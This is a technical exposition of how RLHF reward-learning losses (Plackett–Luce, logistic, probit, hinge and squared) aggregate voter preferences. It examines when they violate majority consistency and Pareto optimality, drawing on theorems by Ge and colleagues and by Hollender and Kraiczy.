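When x is between 2/3 and 0.692, whole rankings and split pairs put different responses first. At x = 0.68, as with 17 voters against 8, split pairs put a first, while whole rankings put b first, with Plackett–Luce worths of about 0.457 for b and 0.428 for a. The smallest electorate of this form where the two methods disagree has 16 voters, 11 of whom prefer a. The range widens if we add a fourth response that every voter ranks below c, with the minority still ranking a last. Split pairs then switch to a at 3/4, and whole rankings at about 0.785.

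### The same votes upside down

If every ranking is reversed, a share x ranks c, b, a and the rest rank a, c, b. Everyone prefers c to b, and the majority ranking is c, b, a. When the rankings are split into pairs, the reversal changes the sign of every logistic reward, so the threshold stays at 2/3, and b has a higher reward than a only when x exceeds it.

The Plackett–Luce loss gives a different answer. If a and b again share the worth w, the conditions for a and b are

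1 − x = w + x/2 and x = w + x/2 + (1 − x) · w/(1 − w).

Eliminating w leaves 3x² + 2x = 2, so x = (√7 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.549. At x = 0.6 the worths are about 0.683 for c, 0.179 for b and 0.138 for a, which gives the majority ranking. The ranking produced by the loss therefore contradicts a 3–2 majority in the original electorate but matches the same majority when every vote is reversed.

The first training step shows where this comes from. If three responses start with equal rewards, ranking a response first raises its reward by 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 of a unit. Ranking it second changes its reward by −1/3 + 1/2 = 1/6, and ranking it last changes it by −1/3 − 1/2 = −5/6. After rescaling and adding a constant, these changes become 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 0 for last, whereas a Borda count gives 2, 1 and 0.

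In the original electorate, each majority voter ranks a first and b second, which puts a ahead by 1 point. Each minority voter ranks b first and a last, which puts b ahead by 3. When every ranking is reversed, each majority voter ranks b second and a last, which puts b ahead by 2, and each minority voter puts a ahead by 3. Under a Borda count, the majority and minority leads are 1 and 2 in both cases. With the Plackett–Luce loss, a and b therefore switch places on the first training step at a majority share of 3/4 in the original electorate and 3/5 in the reversed one. Further training lowers these thresholds to 0.692 and 0.549, but they still differ.

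No points system of this kind satisfies PMC. Noothigattu and colleagues credit this result to Moulin (1983). With K responses, the first step from equal rewards separates neighbouring places j and j + 1 by 1/(K − j). For ten responses, the last two places are nine times as far apart as the first two. This step therefore depends most on which responses people put at the bottom, although a developer may care most about the top.

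Luce knew of this asymmetry in 1959. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) restates his result by comparing two ways of ranking responses. A voter can repeatedly pick the best remaining response or repeatedly discard the worst. If both kinds of choice follow the Plackett–Luce rule and there are at least three responses, the two methods give the same distribution over rankings only when every ranking is equally likely.

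A second model uses the same worths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but discards responses one at a time with probabilities proportional to 1/0.6, 1/0.3 and 1/0.1. Both models give the same probabilities for every pair, so the result for split pairs does not depend on whether the model selects or discards responses. But the ranking b, a, c has probability 0.257 under selection and 0.222 under elimination.

A developer could also fit the elimination model. On the original test electorate, this is equivalent to fitting the usual loss to the upside-down rankings and changing the signs of the rewards, so the model follows the majority once the majority's share reaches 0.549. On the upside-down electorate it would need a share of 0.692, so neither direction is better in general. The choice should depend on how people rank, and an annotator may well begin by discarding the worst answer.

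### Agreement under the model, disagreement among voters

The convergence result of Zhu and colleagues assumes that the Plackett–Luce model is true, so it does not conflict with these calculations. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* notes that if complete rankings follow a Plackett–Luce model, the rankings of any subset follow one with the same worths. For pairs, this is the logistic model. The same worths therefore fit both the rankings and the pairs, and with enough data, minimizing either loss recovers them.

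When voters differ, there may also be no set of worths that matches their votes. Minimizing the Plackett–Luce loss gives the worths whose predicted distribution over whole rankings is closest to the votes, and minimizing the logistic loss does the same for pairs. In the standard case, the Plackett–Luce fit gives the ranking b, a, c a probability of 37%, more than any other, although no voter ranks the responses that way. It gives a, b, c, the ranking of 60% of the voters, only 25%. Adding voters in the same proportions does not reduce this error, because it does not come from a small sample.

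Research on rank-breaking, the practice of splitting rankings into pairs, confirms how much depends on the model. Azari Soufiani and colleagues split rankings to speed up the fitting, but they do not use the logistic loss. They look for worths at which

Σ p(a beats y) · w(y) = w(a) · Σ p(y beats a)

holds for every response a, where the sums run over the other responses y. A win over a response counts in proportion to that response's worth. This method also recovers the true worths when the model holds. Their worked example consists of the two rankings of the test electorate with one voter each, for which the equations give 5/9 for b, 1/3 for a and 1/9 for c.

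Solving the equations for other shares gives a third switching point.

| Method | Original: a above b when x exceeds | Upside down: b above a when x exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce loss | 0.692 | 0.549 |
| Split pairs, logistic loss | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Split pairs, method of moments | 0.618 | never, for x below 1 |

In the upside-down electorate, the method of moments keeps a above b even if 99% of voters prefer b, because the remaining 1% rank a above c, the response with by far the highest worth. All three methods are statistically consistent, meaning they find the true worths given enough data from the model, but consistency implies very little about how they treat a majority.

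On synthetic rankings drawn from a Plackett–Luce model, Azari Soufiani and colleagues found their method with all pairs about as accurate as the full likelihood fit. On 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, it was less accurate, which they attribute to the model fitting the data poorly. But they measured accuracy against the Plackett–Luce fit to all 5,000 rankings, which favours the full likelihood fit. The sushi result therefore shows that the two methods disagree on real rankings, but not which one summarises them better.

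### Which pairs to keep

A developer may keep only some pairs from each ranking, for instance to save computing time. *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) identifies which selections give consistent estimates. For the Plackett–Luce model, a selection is consistent exactly when it compares the response in each place with all those below it or with none of them. For the upside-down model, it must compare the response in each place with all those above it or with none of them. If the noise is symmetric, as in the probit model, only the full set of pairs is consistent. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) proves the corresponding result for likelihood-based fits to Plackett–Luce rankings and allows a different weight for each place.

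The table uses worths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Response a has twice the worth of b, so it should beat b in two of every three comparisons.

| Pairs kept from each ranking | Wins of a over b per loss |
|---|---|
| All three pairs | 2 |
| First against each of the others | 2 |
| Second against last | 2 |
| First against second, second against last | 1.78 |
| Each of the others against last | 2.84 |
| First against last only | 3.5 |

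The last row matters for direct policy training, because taking the best and worst of several responses is an easy way to get a preferred and a rejected one. Under the model this exaggerates differences, and when voters disagree it can also override a majority. In the test electorate, the voters who rank a, b, c contribute only wins of a over c, and the others contribute only wins of b over a. The logistic loss then ranks b, a, c for every x below 1, even when 99% of voters prefer a to b.

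### Partial rankings and unequal choice sets

When a voter names only their top few responses, the Plackett–Luce loss uses only the factors for the places they filled and keeps the unranked responses in the denominators. *Choosing to Rank* shows that these factors define a probability distribution over top lists of a given length. The unanimity argument still holds if everyone saw the same responses and at least one voter listed a. If a voter listed a but not b, exchanging the worths of a and b also raises a numerator.

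When labels name only the best response, as in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, only the first factor of the Plackett–Luce likelihood remains. If all voters choose from the same set, the loss is minimized when each response's worth equals its share of first places, which amounts to plurality voting. On the test electorate, this puts a first whenever x exceeds 1/2, as the majority wants. If every ranking in that electorate is reversed, it puts b below a for every x below 1, because nobody ranks b first. It can also produce a unanimity tie. If everyone ranks c first, a second and b third, then a and b are never picked, and the loss depends only on the sum of their worths.

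Plurality is also sensitive to near-duplicates, which are common when one model generates all the responses. Suppose 40% of voters prefer a short answer a, and 60% prefer a detailed answer, which comes in two versions, b and b′. Each group splits evenly over which version is better. Best-only labels give worths of 0.4 for a and 0.3 for each detailed answer, so a ranks first even though 60% of voters prefer either detailed answer to it. With complete rankings, the Plackett–Luce worths are 0.2 for a and 0.4 for each detailed answer, so a ranks last.

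More irregular labels are harder to use. If an annotator says only which response is fifth best, the likelihood must add up the probabilities of all the rankings that fit. Khetan and Oh note that for place p the number of terms grows like (p − 1)!, so the sum quickly becomes impractical to compute. Splitting the label into all the pairs it implies is fast but gives an inconsistent estimate, which need not approach the true values even with unlimited data. They instead find each response whose place is known exactly, so that every other response is clearly above or below it, and compare it only with the responses below it, weighting those comparisons equally. They also derive weights for the different places, which improve accuracy.

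Voters may also rank different sets of responses. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) points out that under the Plackett–Luce model it makes no difference whether a voter ranked only the responses on offer or ranked every response and had the others removed afterwards. If the rankings follow that model, uneven sets only affect precision. When voters disagree, uneven sets can change the result, partly because they change how much each ranking counts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs and a ranking of three contains 3, so splitting rankings into pairs gives the longer one twelve times as many terms unless the developer corrects for this. The Plackett–Luce loss counts eight choices for the longer ranking and two for the shorter.

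With uneven sets, the Plackett–Luce loss can also reverse a unanimous preference. The exchange argument requires every voter who ranked b to have also ranked a, since otherwise the exchange changes the numerator for b without an offsetting change. The earlier example, in which different voters compared different pairs and c ended up above b although all five preferred b, applies unchanged because a pair is a choice set of two.

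## When rewards must be computed from features

When each option's reward can be set freely and every pair is compared equally often, none of the five losses reverses a unanimous preference. All five can once the reward is a weighted sum of features, because the same few weights have to fit every comparison. Large differences that people disagree about influence those weights much more than a small difference that everybody likes.

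### A theorem that covers four of the losses

Theorem 3.1 of Ge and colleagues applies to any method that chooses the weights by minimising the total loss L over pairs. For a loss f of the margin, the theorem requires that f is never negative and that some margin has a loss below f(0). In addition, one of these must hold:

- f is convex and never rises as the margin grows.
- f is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight pieces. In this case f may rise.

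For every such method, there is an electorate on which it violates both Pareto optimality and PMC. Neither missing comparisons nor inexpressible preferences can explain the failure, because in the proof every voter ranks all the responses and, for each voter, some weights reproduce that voter's ranking.

All four pairwise losses meet the conditions.

| Loss | f(0) | Lowest value | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
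| Logistic | 0.69 | 0, never reached | strictly convex, always falling |
| Probit | 0.69 | 0, never reached | strictly convex, always falling |
| Hinge | 1 | 0, from a margin of 1 | convex with straight pieces, never rises |
| Squared | 1 | 0, at a margin of 1 | strictly convex, rises beyond 1 |

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, restates the theorem with a shorter proof and makes the same check for the logistic loss. The theorem does not cover the Plackett–Luce loss, which needs its own calculation because it is not a sum over pairs. Its penalty for one choice depends on the rewards of all the responses still available.

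PMC applies only if some weights produce the majority ranking, and there may be no such weights even when every voter's own ranking is possible. Ge and colleagues give an example with three features. Six responses have a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others, and a compromise response has 1/4 on all three. Three voters each care mostly about a different feature, and all of them rank the compromise second. It beats every other response by at least 2–1, yet no weights can put it first. Its reward is a quarter of the sum of the weights, which is at most three quarters of the largest weight, and another response has a reward equal to the largest weight.

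### Four responses and five voters

A unanimity reversal can occur with only two features and four responses. For example, the first feature could be length and the second accuracy, both measured relative to response c.

| Response | Length | Accuracy | Value to each of four voters | Value to the fifth voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
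| c′ | −0.01 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

Four voters have the weights (1, 4), so they value accuracy four times as much as length. The fifth has the weights (−1, 0) and only wants short answers. Response c′ is slightly shorter and slightly more accurate than c. For the four voters, the added accuracy outweighs the lost length, and the fifth prefers the shorter response, so all five prefer c′ to c. The majority ranking is a, b, c′, c, which is also the four voters' own ranking. The weights (1, 4) therefore produce it, so PMC requires it.

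If the fitted weights are w₁ and w₂, the reward of c is 0 and the reward of c′ is −0.01w₁ + 0.004w₂. Response c′ therefore ranks above c only if w₂ is more than 2.5 times w₁.

For the squared loss with a target margin of 1, the best margin is 0.6 for each of the five pairs with a 4–1 vote and 1 for c′ over c. Setting the slope with respect to each weight to zero gives

11.060w₁ + 6.008w₂ = 4.202

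6.008w₁ + 3.984w₂ = 2.399

and the solution is w₁ ≈ 0.292 and w₂ ≈ 0.162.

For the hinge loss with a threshold of 1, the optimum is (1, 0), where the margins of a over b and b over c are both exactly 1. The loss has a kink at that margin, so the push from a pair with a 4–1 vote can take any value from −1 to 3. Pushes of 2.098 from a over b and 2.972 from b over c balance the pushes from the other four pairs on both weights. Both values lie strictly inside the range, so the optimum is unique.

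The other three losses need a numerical solution.

| Loss | Weights | a | b | c | c′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | (0.292, 0.162) | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.0023 |
| Hinge | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.0100 |
| Logistic | (0.739, 0.319) | 1.80 | 1.06 | 0 | −0.0061 |
| Probit | (0.426, 0.212) | 1.06 | 0.64 | 0 | −0.0034 |
| Plackett–Luce | (0.56, 0.95) | 2.07 | 1.51 | 0 | −0.0018 |

All five losses rank c above c′, although every voter prefers c′. This violates Pareto optimality. It also violates PMC, because the majority ranking places c′ above c.

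The Plackett–Luce loss comes closest to passing, with w₂ about 1.7 times w₁. For the four pairwise losses, w₂/w₁ is at most 0.56. If the accuracy of c′ were 0.007 instead of 0.004, a ratio above 1.43 would be enough to pass, so the Plackett–Luce loss would rank c′ above c, while the pairwise losses would still rank it below.

The restriction to two weights causes the reversal. When each reward can be set freely, the squared loss gives 0.45 to a, 0.15 to b, −0.05 to c′ and −0.55 to c, which matches the majority ranking. The logistic loss produces the same ranking because both losses rank the alternatives by Borda score.

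Under the logistic loss with free rewards, the observed wins of every response equal its expected wins. When the rewards are computed from two weighted features, the fit only has to meet one condition for each feature. If we multiply each response's observed minus expected wins by its value on that feature and add up the results, the sum must be zero.

| Response | Observed wins | Expected wins |
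|---|---|---|
| a | 12 | 12.0 |
| b | 9 | 9.0 |
| c′ | 7 | 4.5 |
| c | 2 | 4.5 |

The fit is nearly exact for a and b. It is off by 2.5 wins for both c′ and c, but these errors almost cancel in the feature totals because the two responses have almost the same features.

### Why the near-copy cannot turn the weights

Avoiding the reversal would require shifting weight from length to accuracy until w₂ reached 2.5w₁, at which point c′ and c would tie. The best weights with this ratio lower the logistic loss on the five comparisons between c′ and c by about 0.015 but raise it on the other 25 by about 0.153.

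The proof of Theorem 3.1 builds a general argument from this imbalance. It starts with only a, b and c, in the same positions as above. A share p of the voters ranks them a, b, c, and the rest rank them in reverse. The two weights can produce any reward differences among these three responses, so computing rewards from features does not restrict them yet. Voters split in the same proportions on all three pairs, so for a convex loss it is optimal to put b's reward halfway between those of a and c. Because w₂ equals twice b's reward minus a's, this makes w₂ = 0. With a strictly convex loss, w₂ must be 0, so the second feature has no effect on the rewards. For the hinge loss, several sets of weights can be optimal, but Ge and colleagues show that for a suitable p all of them have w₁ above some positive number and w₂ below some limit.

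The next step adds a copy of each response with the same features. Every comparison among the originals now appears four times, and the comparisons between a response and its own copy add only a constant to the loss, so the best weights stay the same.

Finally, the copies move slightly. The copy of c moves to (−ε, sε), where s is small enough that w₁ exceeds s·w₂. The total loss changes continuously with ε, so for a small enough ε the best weights stay close to the old ones, and the copy gets a lower reward than c even though both groups of voters prefer the copy.

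The printed proof mistakenly gives the first group of voters the direction (1, 1), under which the copy of c has value −(1 − s)ε and so ranks below c instead of above it. Any direction (1, t) with t above 1/s produces the intended ranking when ε is small, so the theorem still holds. The example above uses s = 0.4 and t = 4.

Hollender and Kraiczy point out that copying a single response is enough, which reduces the six responses to four. In our example, if c′ lay exactly on c, the squared loss would give the weights (0.300, 0.150). Moving c′ to its actual position changes them only to (0.292, 0.162).

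The squared loss still ranks c′ below c if c′ moves further from c in the same direction, until c′ reaches about (−0.175, 0.070), where its distance from c is almost a fifth of the distance between a and b. More data on this pair would also correct the ranking, but the voters would have to compare c′ with c at least 19 times as often as any other pair.

Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on the length of the weight vector. In their simplest example, a single voter with weights (0.5, 1) compares three responses at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). The voter likes the first best and the third slightly more than the second. If the weight vector can have any length, the logistic loss approaches zero only in directions that rank all three correctly. If it must have length 1, the weights that minimize the loss lie within half a degree of (1, 0) and rank the second response above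 the third. This happens because a large margin for the first response reduces the loss more than a tiny margin between the other two.

With several voters, disagreement limits the size of the weights even without an explicit constraint. Every disputed pair has votes on both sides, so a very large margin in either direction produces a high loss. Pairs whose feature differences are large, or lie in directions common to many pairs, then have the most influence on the fitted weights.

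### Polynomials and small networks

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that using more flexible, polynomial reward functions does not solve the problem, whatever degree is fixed in advance. These rewards can fail both Pareto optimality and PMC under any loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, provided that raising the winner's reward from a margin of zero lowers the loss. The logistic, probit and squared losses meet these conditions, but the hinge loss does not because it has straight pieces and a kink.

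The proof uses two features, x and y, and three voters. Two voters care only about x and the third only about y, and all three prefer higher values. For rewards of degree d, it uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is four for linear rewards, eight for quadratic ones and 112 for degree 10.

Two of the responses start at the same point, (0, 0). The best free rewards for this arrangement follow the majority's ranking by x. The proof places the other responses on d parallel lines, d + 1 to a line, so that −x − y gives each of them exactly its best free reward. This works because responses with more x have much less y. No other polynomial of degree d or less takes the same values at all these points, so −x − y is the only optimum. One of the two responses at (0, 0) then moves to a point with slightly more of both features. No voter wants less of either feature, and all three prefer the response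 that moved to the one that stayed. Its reward is lower, however, because the fitted polynomial is still close to −x − y and so falls when either feature rises.

A similar result holds for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the features and replaces negative results with zero, and the reward is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. For any fixed number of units, two or more, Pareto optimality can fail under some finite limit on the size of the network's parameters. The conditions on the loss are the same as for polynomials. Hollender and Kraiczy state this theorem only for Pareto optimality, but in their example two of the three voters share one ranking, so the output also contradicts the majority ranking.

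This construction needs 27 responses for two units, 1,683 for ten and about 1.5 million for a hundred. It needs so many because a network with d units can divide the plane into roughly d²/2 regions, each with a different slope, and the data have to determine the slope in enough of them.

These theorems show that every fixed model class fails on some dataset, but not that any single dataset makes every class fail. In the four-response example, a quadratic reward function can give the responses any rewards, including the best free ones, so it would rank c′ above c. But it would have to be very steep between c and c′, whose free rewards under the squared loss differ by 0.5 over a distance of only 0.011. Those of a and b differ by 0.3 over a distance of 1. A reward function this steep may respond just as strongly to other tiny differences that nobody cares about, and the usual methods for preventing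 overfitting would flatten it.

### Even coverage of directions

Developers could change the comparisons instead of the model. Under linear rewards, a voter's choice between two responses depends only on the direction of the difference between their features, and the length of that difference affects only the margin. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore extend Pareto optimality to all directions, including those that never occur in the data. Their version requires the reward to rise in any direction that every voter prefers.

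They prove that linear rewards satisfy this stronger requirement if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly, all differences have the same length, and at least two voters have different directions. The theorem requires a differentiable convex loss that is bounded below, never rises with the margin, and has a negative slope at zero. The logistic and probit losses qualify. The hinge loss has a kink and the squared loss rises beyond its target, so the theorem covers neither.

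A mirror argument gives the result for all four losses. Suppose every voter prefers direction x, but the fitted weights give it a negative reward. Reflecting the weights in the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to x (a line in two dimensions) preserves their length and reduces their angle with every voter's direction.

With uniform directions, a voter's loss is lower when their angle to the weights is smaller. A voter at angle α to the weights disagrees with them on a share α/180° of the comparisons. Each disagreement at a margin of size t gives a loss of f(−t) instead of f(t), which is larger under all four loss functions. The reflection therefore lowers every voter's loss, so the original weights were not optimal. The reward for x also cannot be exactly zero, because some nearby direction that everyone prefers would then have a negative reward.

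For the squared loss we can find the weights directly. In two dimensions, let v be the unit direction of one voter, and consider all comparison directions that this voter prefers, which form a half circle. Integrating these directions over the half circle gives 2v. The slope of the squared loss for this voter is zero when (π/2)·w = 2T·v, where T is the target margin. Adding up n voters gives

w = (4T/πn) · (sum of the voters' unit directions).

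If every voter prefers direction x, each term of the sum gives x a positive reward, so the total does too.

The fitted weights can still contradict the majority. Suppose three voters have directions at 0°, 10° and 80°. The fitted weights point in the direction of the sum of their unit vectors, (2.158, 1.158), which is at about 28°. The majority always agrees with the voter at 10°, because in every comparison at least one of the other two does. PMC therefore requires weights at exactly 10°. The fitted weights are 18° away and contradict a 2–1 majority in about 10% of all comparisons.

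The logistic loss gives exactly the same direction. For both losses, the extra loss from a disagreement, f(−t) − f(t), is proportional to t. Under the hinge loss, this difference grows more slowly once t passes the threshold, so the distant voter at 80° has less influence and the weights point at about 24°. Under the probit loss, it grows faster than t, and the weights point at about 29°.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that PMC fails on uniform data for every strictly convex loss that meets the conditions of their positive theorem, including the logistic and probit losses. They also doubt that PMC is a good requirement here. If two groups have different directions, PMC makes the reward follow the larger group completely and jump to the other group's direction when a few voters change sides. In many applications a compromise may be better. This objection is reasonable when the directions express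 degrees of emphasis, such as how much accuracy matters compared with length. It is weaker if the minority wants something the majority considers harmful.

The table shows which losses meet the conditions of each theorem. A "no" means only that the theorem does not cover the loss.

| Result | Logistic | Probit | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rewards can fail both tests | yes | yes | yes | yes |
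| Polynomial rewards of fixed degree can fail both tests | yes | yes | no | yes |
| ReLU networks of fixed width can fail Pareto optimality | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Uniform data restore Pareto optimality for linear rewards | yes | yes | no | no |
| Uniform data do not restore PMC | yes | yes | no | no |

Uniform directions do not rule out reversals if lengths vary with direction. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the logistic loss can again reverse a unanimous preference when differences are slightly longer along one feature than along the other. Their example has two groups of voters, nearly equal in size, with nearly opposite directions. Lengths that vary independently of direction and voter do not cause this reversal.

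Developers can make the differences equally long by dividing each one by its norm before computing the loss. In the four-response example, this gives the comparison between c′ and c as much influence as any other. The squared loss then produces weights of about (−0.02, 1.17) and ranks c′ above c, as all five voters want. But it also ranks b slightly above a, although four of the five voters prefer a. The directions are still far from uniform, because most of the differences combine length and accuracy.

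### Why some tables credit these losses with Pareto optimality

The comparison table in An and colleagues lists the logistic and hinge losses as satisfying Pareto optimality. Its caption refers to "(linear) RLHF-style social choice" and cites Ge and colleagues, who prove that these losses do not satisfy Pareto optimality when rewards are linear.

The table's notes justify the entry on the grounds that Borda-like scoring satisfies Pareto optimality. That result is for free rewards, and the paper's experiments also give each response its own free reward, so the entry does not extend to linear rewards. Neither does the table's entry for rules based only on majority directions, since Ge and colleagues prove that all such rules fail Pareto optimality under linear rewards.

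An and colleagues say elsewhere that their claims about voting rules hold only within the rankings a model can produce. This qualification is harmless for some rules, but the selected ranking can violate Pareto optimality even when the model can produce one that satisfies it. In the four-response example, the weights (1, 4) give a ranking that respects every unanimous preference, but none of the five losses selects such a ranking.

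### From fixed features to large networks

The theorem for linear rewards applies directly if developers freeze a language model and train only a final linear layer on its features. With n features, linear rewards can match any free rewards on up to n + 1 responses, unless the responses' feature vectors are affinely dependent. Language models typically have thousands of features, so a linear reward may behave like a free one on a small dataset. Preference datasets, such as the one used for SLiC-HF, often contain more responses than that.

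Developers often train the whole network, which also changes the features. The theorem then no longer applies as stated, but part of its reasoning does. If training reaches a minimum of the total loss, the last layer must be optimal for the final features. The learned reward can therefore still reverse a unanimous preference between two responses if their final features are nearly the same. Training could also move those features apart, and a large network has many ways to do this. The theorems do not determine which happens.

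Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their negative results extend to networks of any fixed depth and width on frozen features, and to transformers of fixed architecture, with suitable limits on the parameters. If true, this would mean only that a bad dataset exists for each architecture. The known constructions require every response to be placed very precisely, and larger networks require more responses. Ordinary preference data are unlikely to match such a construction.

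The four-response example is more worrying in this respect because it requires little precision. It needs only a small improvement that all the voters want and larger disputed differences that push the weights the other way. Such pairs could be common when one model generates all the responses, since two samples may differ by a single corrected fact. The reward difference in such a pair is also small. Under the logistic loss, c leads c′ by 0.006, so a policy trained on these rewards with β = 0.1 and a neutral reference model would make c about 6% more probable than c′. The harm grows if training can keep moving in the same direction, because each further step raises the reward even though all the voters dislike it.

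All these results rely on the assumption that each voter's preferences are linear in the model's features. Hollender and Kraiczy support this assumption with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that directions in a model's feature space approximate some high-level concepts. They consider the assumption more realistic when the voters are a few written principles than when they are many human raters. Unanimity is also more common among a few principles, so the failure has more opportunities to occur there.

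Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures how often trained reward models reverse unanimous preferences. Developers could test this directly by collecting pairs of similar responses on which all raters agree and counting how often the reward model ranks a pair the other way. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest a check that needs no new labels. Developers can scale the feature differences in a dataset to equal length and use principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the most variation, to see whether a few directions dominate. If they do, developers can give more weight to comparisons in the neglected directions or collect more of them.

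## Labels and losses that do follow majorities

Developers can make training follow a consistent majority by replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's answer, or by using a loss that stops growing once a pair is clearly in the wrong order. With free rewards, either change ranks *a* first in the test electorate at every share above 1/2. The first discards the size of each majority, and the second makes the loss non-convex and harder to minimise. Under linear rewards, training can still reverse a unanimous preference with either change.

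### Why a narrow majority cannot lift a response to the top

Suppose all voters rank nine responses b₁ to b₉ in that order. A share x of them puts a tenth response, a, above all nine, and the rest put it below all nine. The majority ranking places response a last when x is just under 1/2 and first when x is just over 1/2.

The fitted rewards cannot jump like this. At x = 1/2, response a ties with every other response. If we reverse the order of the nine and change the sign of every reward, the total of any pairwise loss stays the same. A strictly convex loss has only one set of fitted rewards here, up to an additive constant, so they must be symmetric, with a in the middle of the chain. They change continuously with x, so a slight majority leaves a near the middle.

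For the logistic and squared losses, Borda scores give the exact position of response a. It overtakes bⱼ when x exceeds 1 − j/10. With support from 51% of voters, a ranks fifth out of ten. It rises one place with each additional tenth of the voters, up to the 90% limit given earlier for ten responses.

Convexity explains why a stays so low. Putting a at the top would contradict all nine of the minority's comparisons, by wider margins further down the chain. A convex loss that is decreasing at a margin of zero grows at least in proportion to the size of the error. The loss on the majority's comparisons doesn't fall by a matching amount, because it flattens out or, for the squared loss, starts to rise. A few dissenters can therefore outweigh a slightly larger majority. The two remedies are to remove the dissenters' comparisons or to limit how much loss each one can add.

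### Training on majority labels

Ge and colleagues study a loss that includes each pair only once, in the direction the majority prefers:

L_maj(r) = Σ f(r(a) − r(b)), summing over pairs in which most voters prefer a to b.

Their Theorem 3.6 shows that this satisfies PMC for any loss, convex or not, that never rises with the margin and falls below f(0) somewhere. The proof multiplies weights that produce the majority ranking by a growing number. Every margin in the sum then grows without limit, so every term approaches its lowest value. Any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong, which adds at least f(0) to the total, so only the majority ranking can bring the total arbitrarily close to its lowest value. The theorem covers the logistic, probit and hinge losses, with free or linear rewards, as long as some rewards of the chosen kind produce the majority ranking.

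The squared loss rises beyond its target, so it needs a separate calculation. With free rewards and equal comparison counts, the formula for its best rewards still applies, but wins and losses now refer to whole pairs. With k responses and a target margin T,

r(a) = T · (pairs a wins − pairs a loses)/k.

In voting theory, a response's Copeland score is the number of pairs it wins. In the test electorate, a wins both its pairs, b wins one and loses one, and c loses both. With T = 1, the rewards for a, b and c are 0.67, 0 and −0.67, in the same order as the majority ranking.

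With linear rewards, the squared loss can rank a response below one that every voter likes less, even when it is trained on majority labels. In the earlier example with four responses described by length and accuracy, all five voters prefer c′ to c, and the majority ranking is a, b, c′, c. Majority labels change the best weights from (0.292, 0.162) to (0.492, 0.261), but c still ranks above c′.

Minimizing the hinge loss gives the right result in this example but requires extreme weights. The total loss reaches zero only if the weight on length is at least 1 and the weight on accuracy is at least 252.5, because the tiny difference between c′ and c must also produce a margin of 1. Any limit on the size of the weights could reverse the result. Training on consistent majority labels amounts to training on a single voter, and Hollender and Kraiczy showed that a limit on the weights can reverse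 even a single voter's preference. Theorem 3.6 assumes no such limit.

### The cost under linear rewards

With free rewards, ranking by Copeland score also respects unanimity. If every voter prefers a to b, then a beats b and every response that b beats, so a has at least one more win than b.

Theorem 3.7 of Ge and colleagues shows that when rewards are linear, no rule that uses only the direction of each majority keeps this guarantee. Their example extends the earlier compromise example from three features to four. Eight responses have 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others, and the compromise, c*, has 1/5 on all four. As before, c* beats every other response by a majority, but no weights can put it first.

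Some response must therefore rank above c*. In each electorate that Ge and colleagues construct, five voters each put one of the four positive responses first and c* second. For every response that the rule might place above c*, they give an electorate in which nobody ranks that response first, so all five voters prefer c* to it. These electorates have the same majority directions, so a rule that uses only those directions gives the same ranking in each and breaks a unanimous preference in one of them. The printed majorities contain a cycle among the four positive responses, so no majority ranking exists, although the main text describes this as a case with a majority ranking that no weights can produce. The proof does not need a majority ranking.

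Ge and colleagues also propose a rule that satisfies both Pareto optimality and PMC, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. The rule requires the output to respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that some weights can put first under that constraint, it chooses the one with the highest Copeland score, and it fills each later place in the same way. Checking whether some weights can put a response in a given place is a linear program, and the number of checks grows with the square of the number of responses.

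This is a procedure for choosing a ranking, so developers could not simply replace the logistic loss with it, and they would need to know which preferences are unanimous. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this from samples, but agreement among five raters is weak evidence that everyone agrees. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* uses a single linear program and claims that every feasible solution satisfies Pareto optimality, PMC and Condorcet consistency. In the nine-response example, no purely linear reward can be Condorcet consistent, so the program must either have no feasible solution or use rewards that are not purely linear.

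### One label per pair

Standard RLHF may already train on something like majority labels. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that it works well in practice, despite failing the majority tests, because developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. They assume that exactly one person labels each pair of responses to a prompt, possibly a different person for each pair. Every vote is then 1–0, so a Borda count becomes a Copeland count, and the logistic loss satisfies PMC and Condorcet consistency.

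The published proof sets the slope of the loss to zero, which assumes that some finite rewards minimize the loss. When 1–0 labels form a ranking, no finite rewards do. The conclusion still holds because the argument behind Theorem 3.6 covers this case. Adding a small penalty on squared rewards also restores both the finite minimum and the Copeland order.

The assumption itself is a bigger problem, because the "majority" on each pair is now one person. Suppose a different randomly chosen voter from the test electorate labels each of the three pairs. The labels produce the majority ranking a, b, c with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. They put b first with probability 40%, and in the remaining 24% they form a cycle, so all three rewards are equal. If one random voter labels all three pairs, the labels give the majority ranking 60% of the time. The theorem guarantees that the rewards match the labels,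 which may differ from the population's majority preferences.

Xiao and colleagues cite the InstructGPT procedure to support their assumption. In that procedure, a labeller ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. They add that they know of no requirement for labellers to give a strict ranking. But one person's ranking cannot contain a cycle, so for this procedure the theorem implies only that the fit reproduces that ranking.

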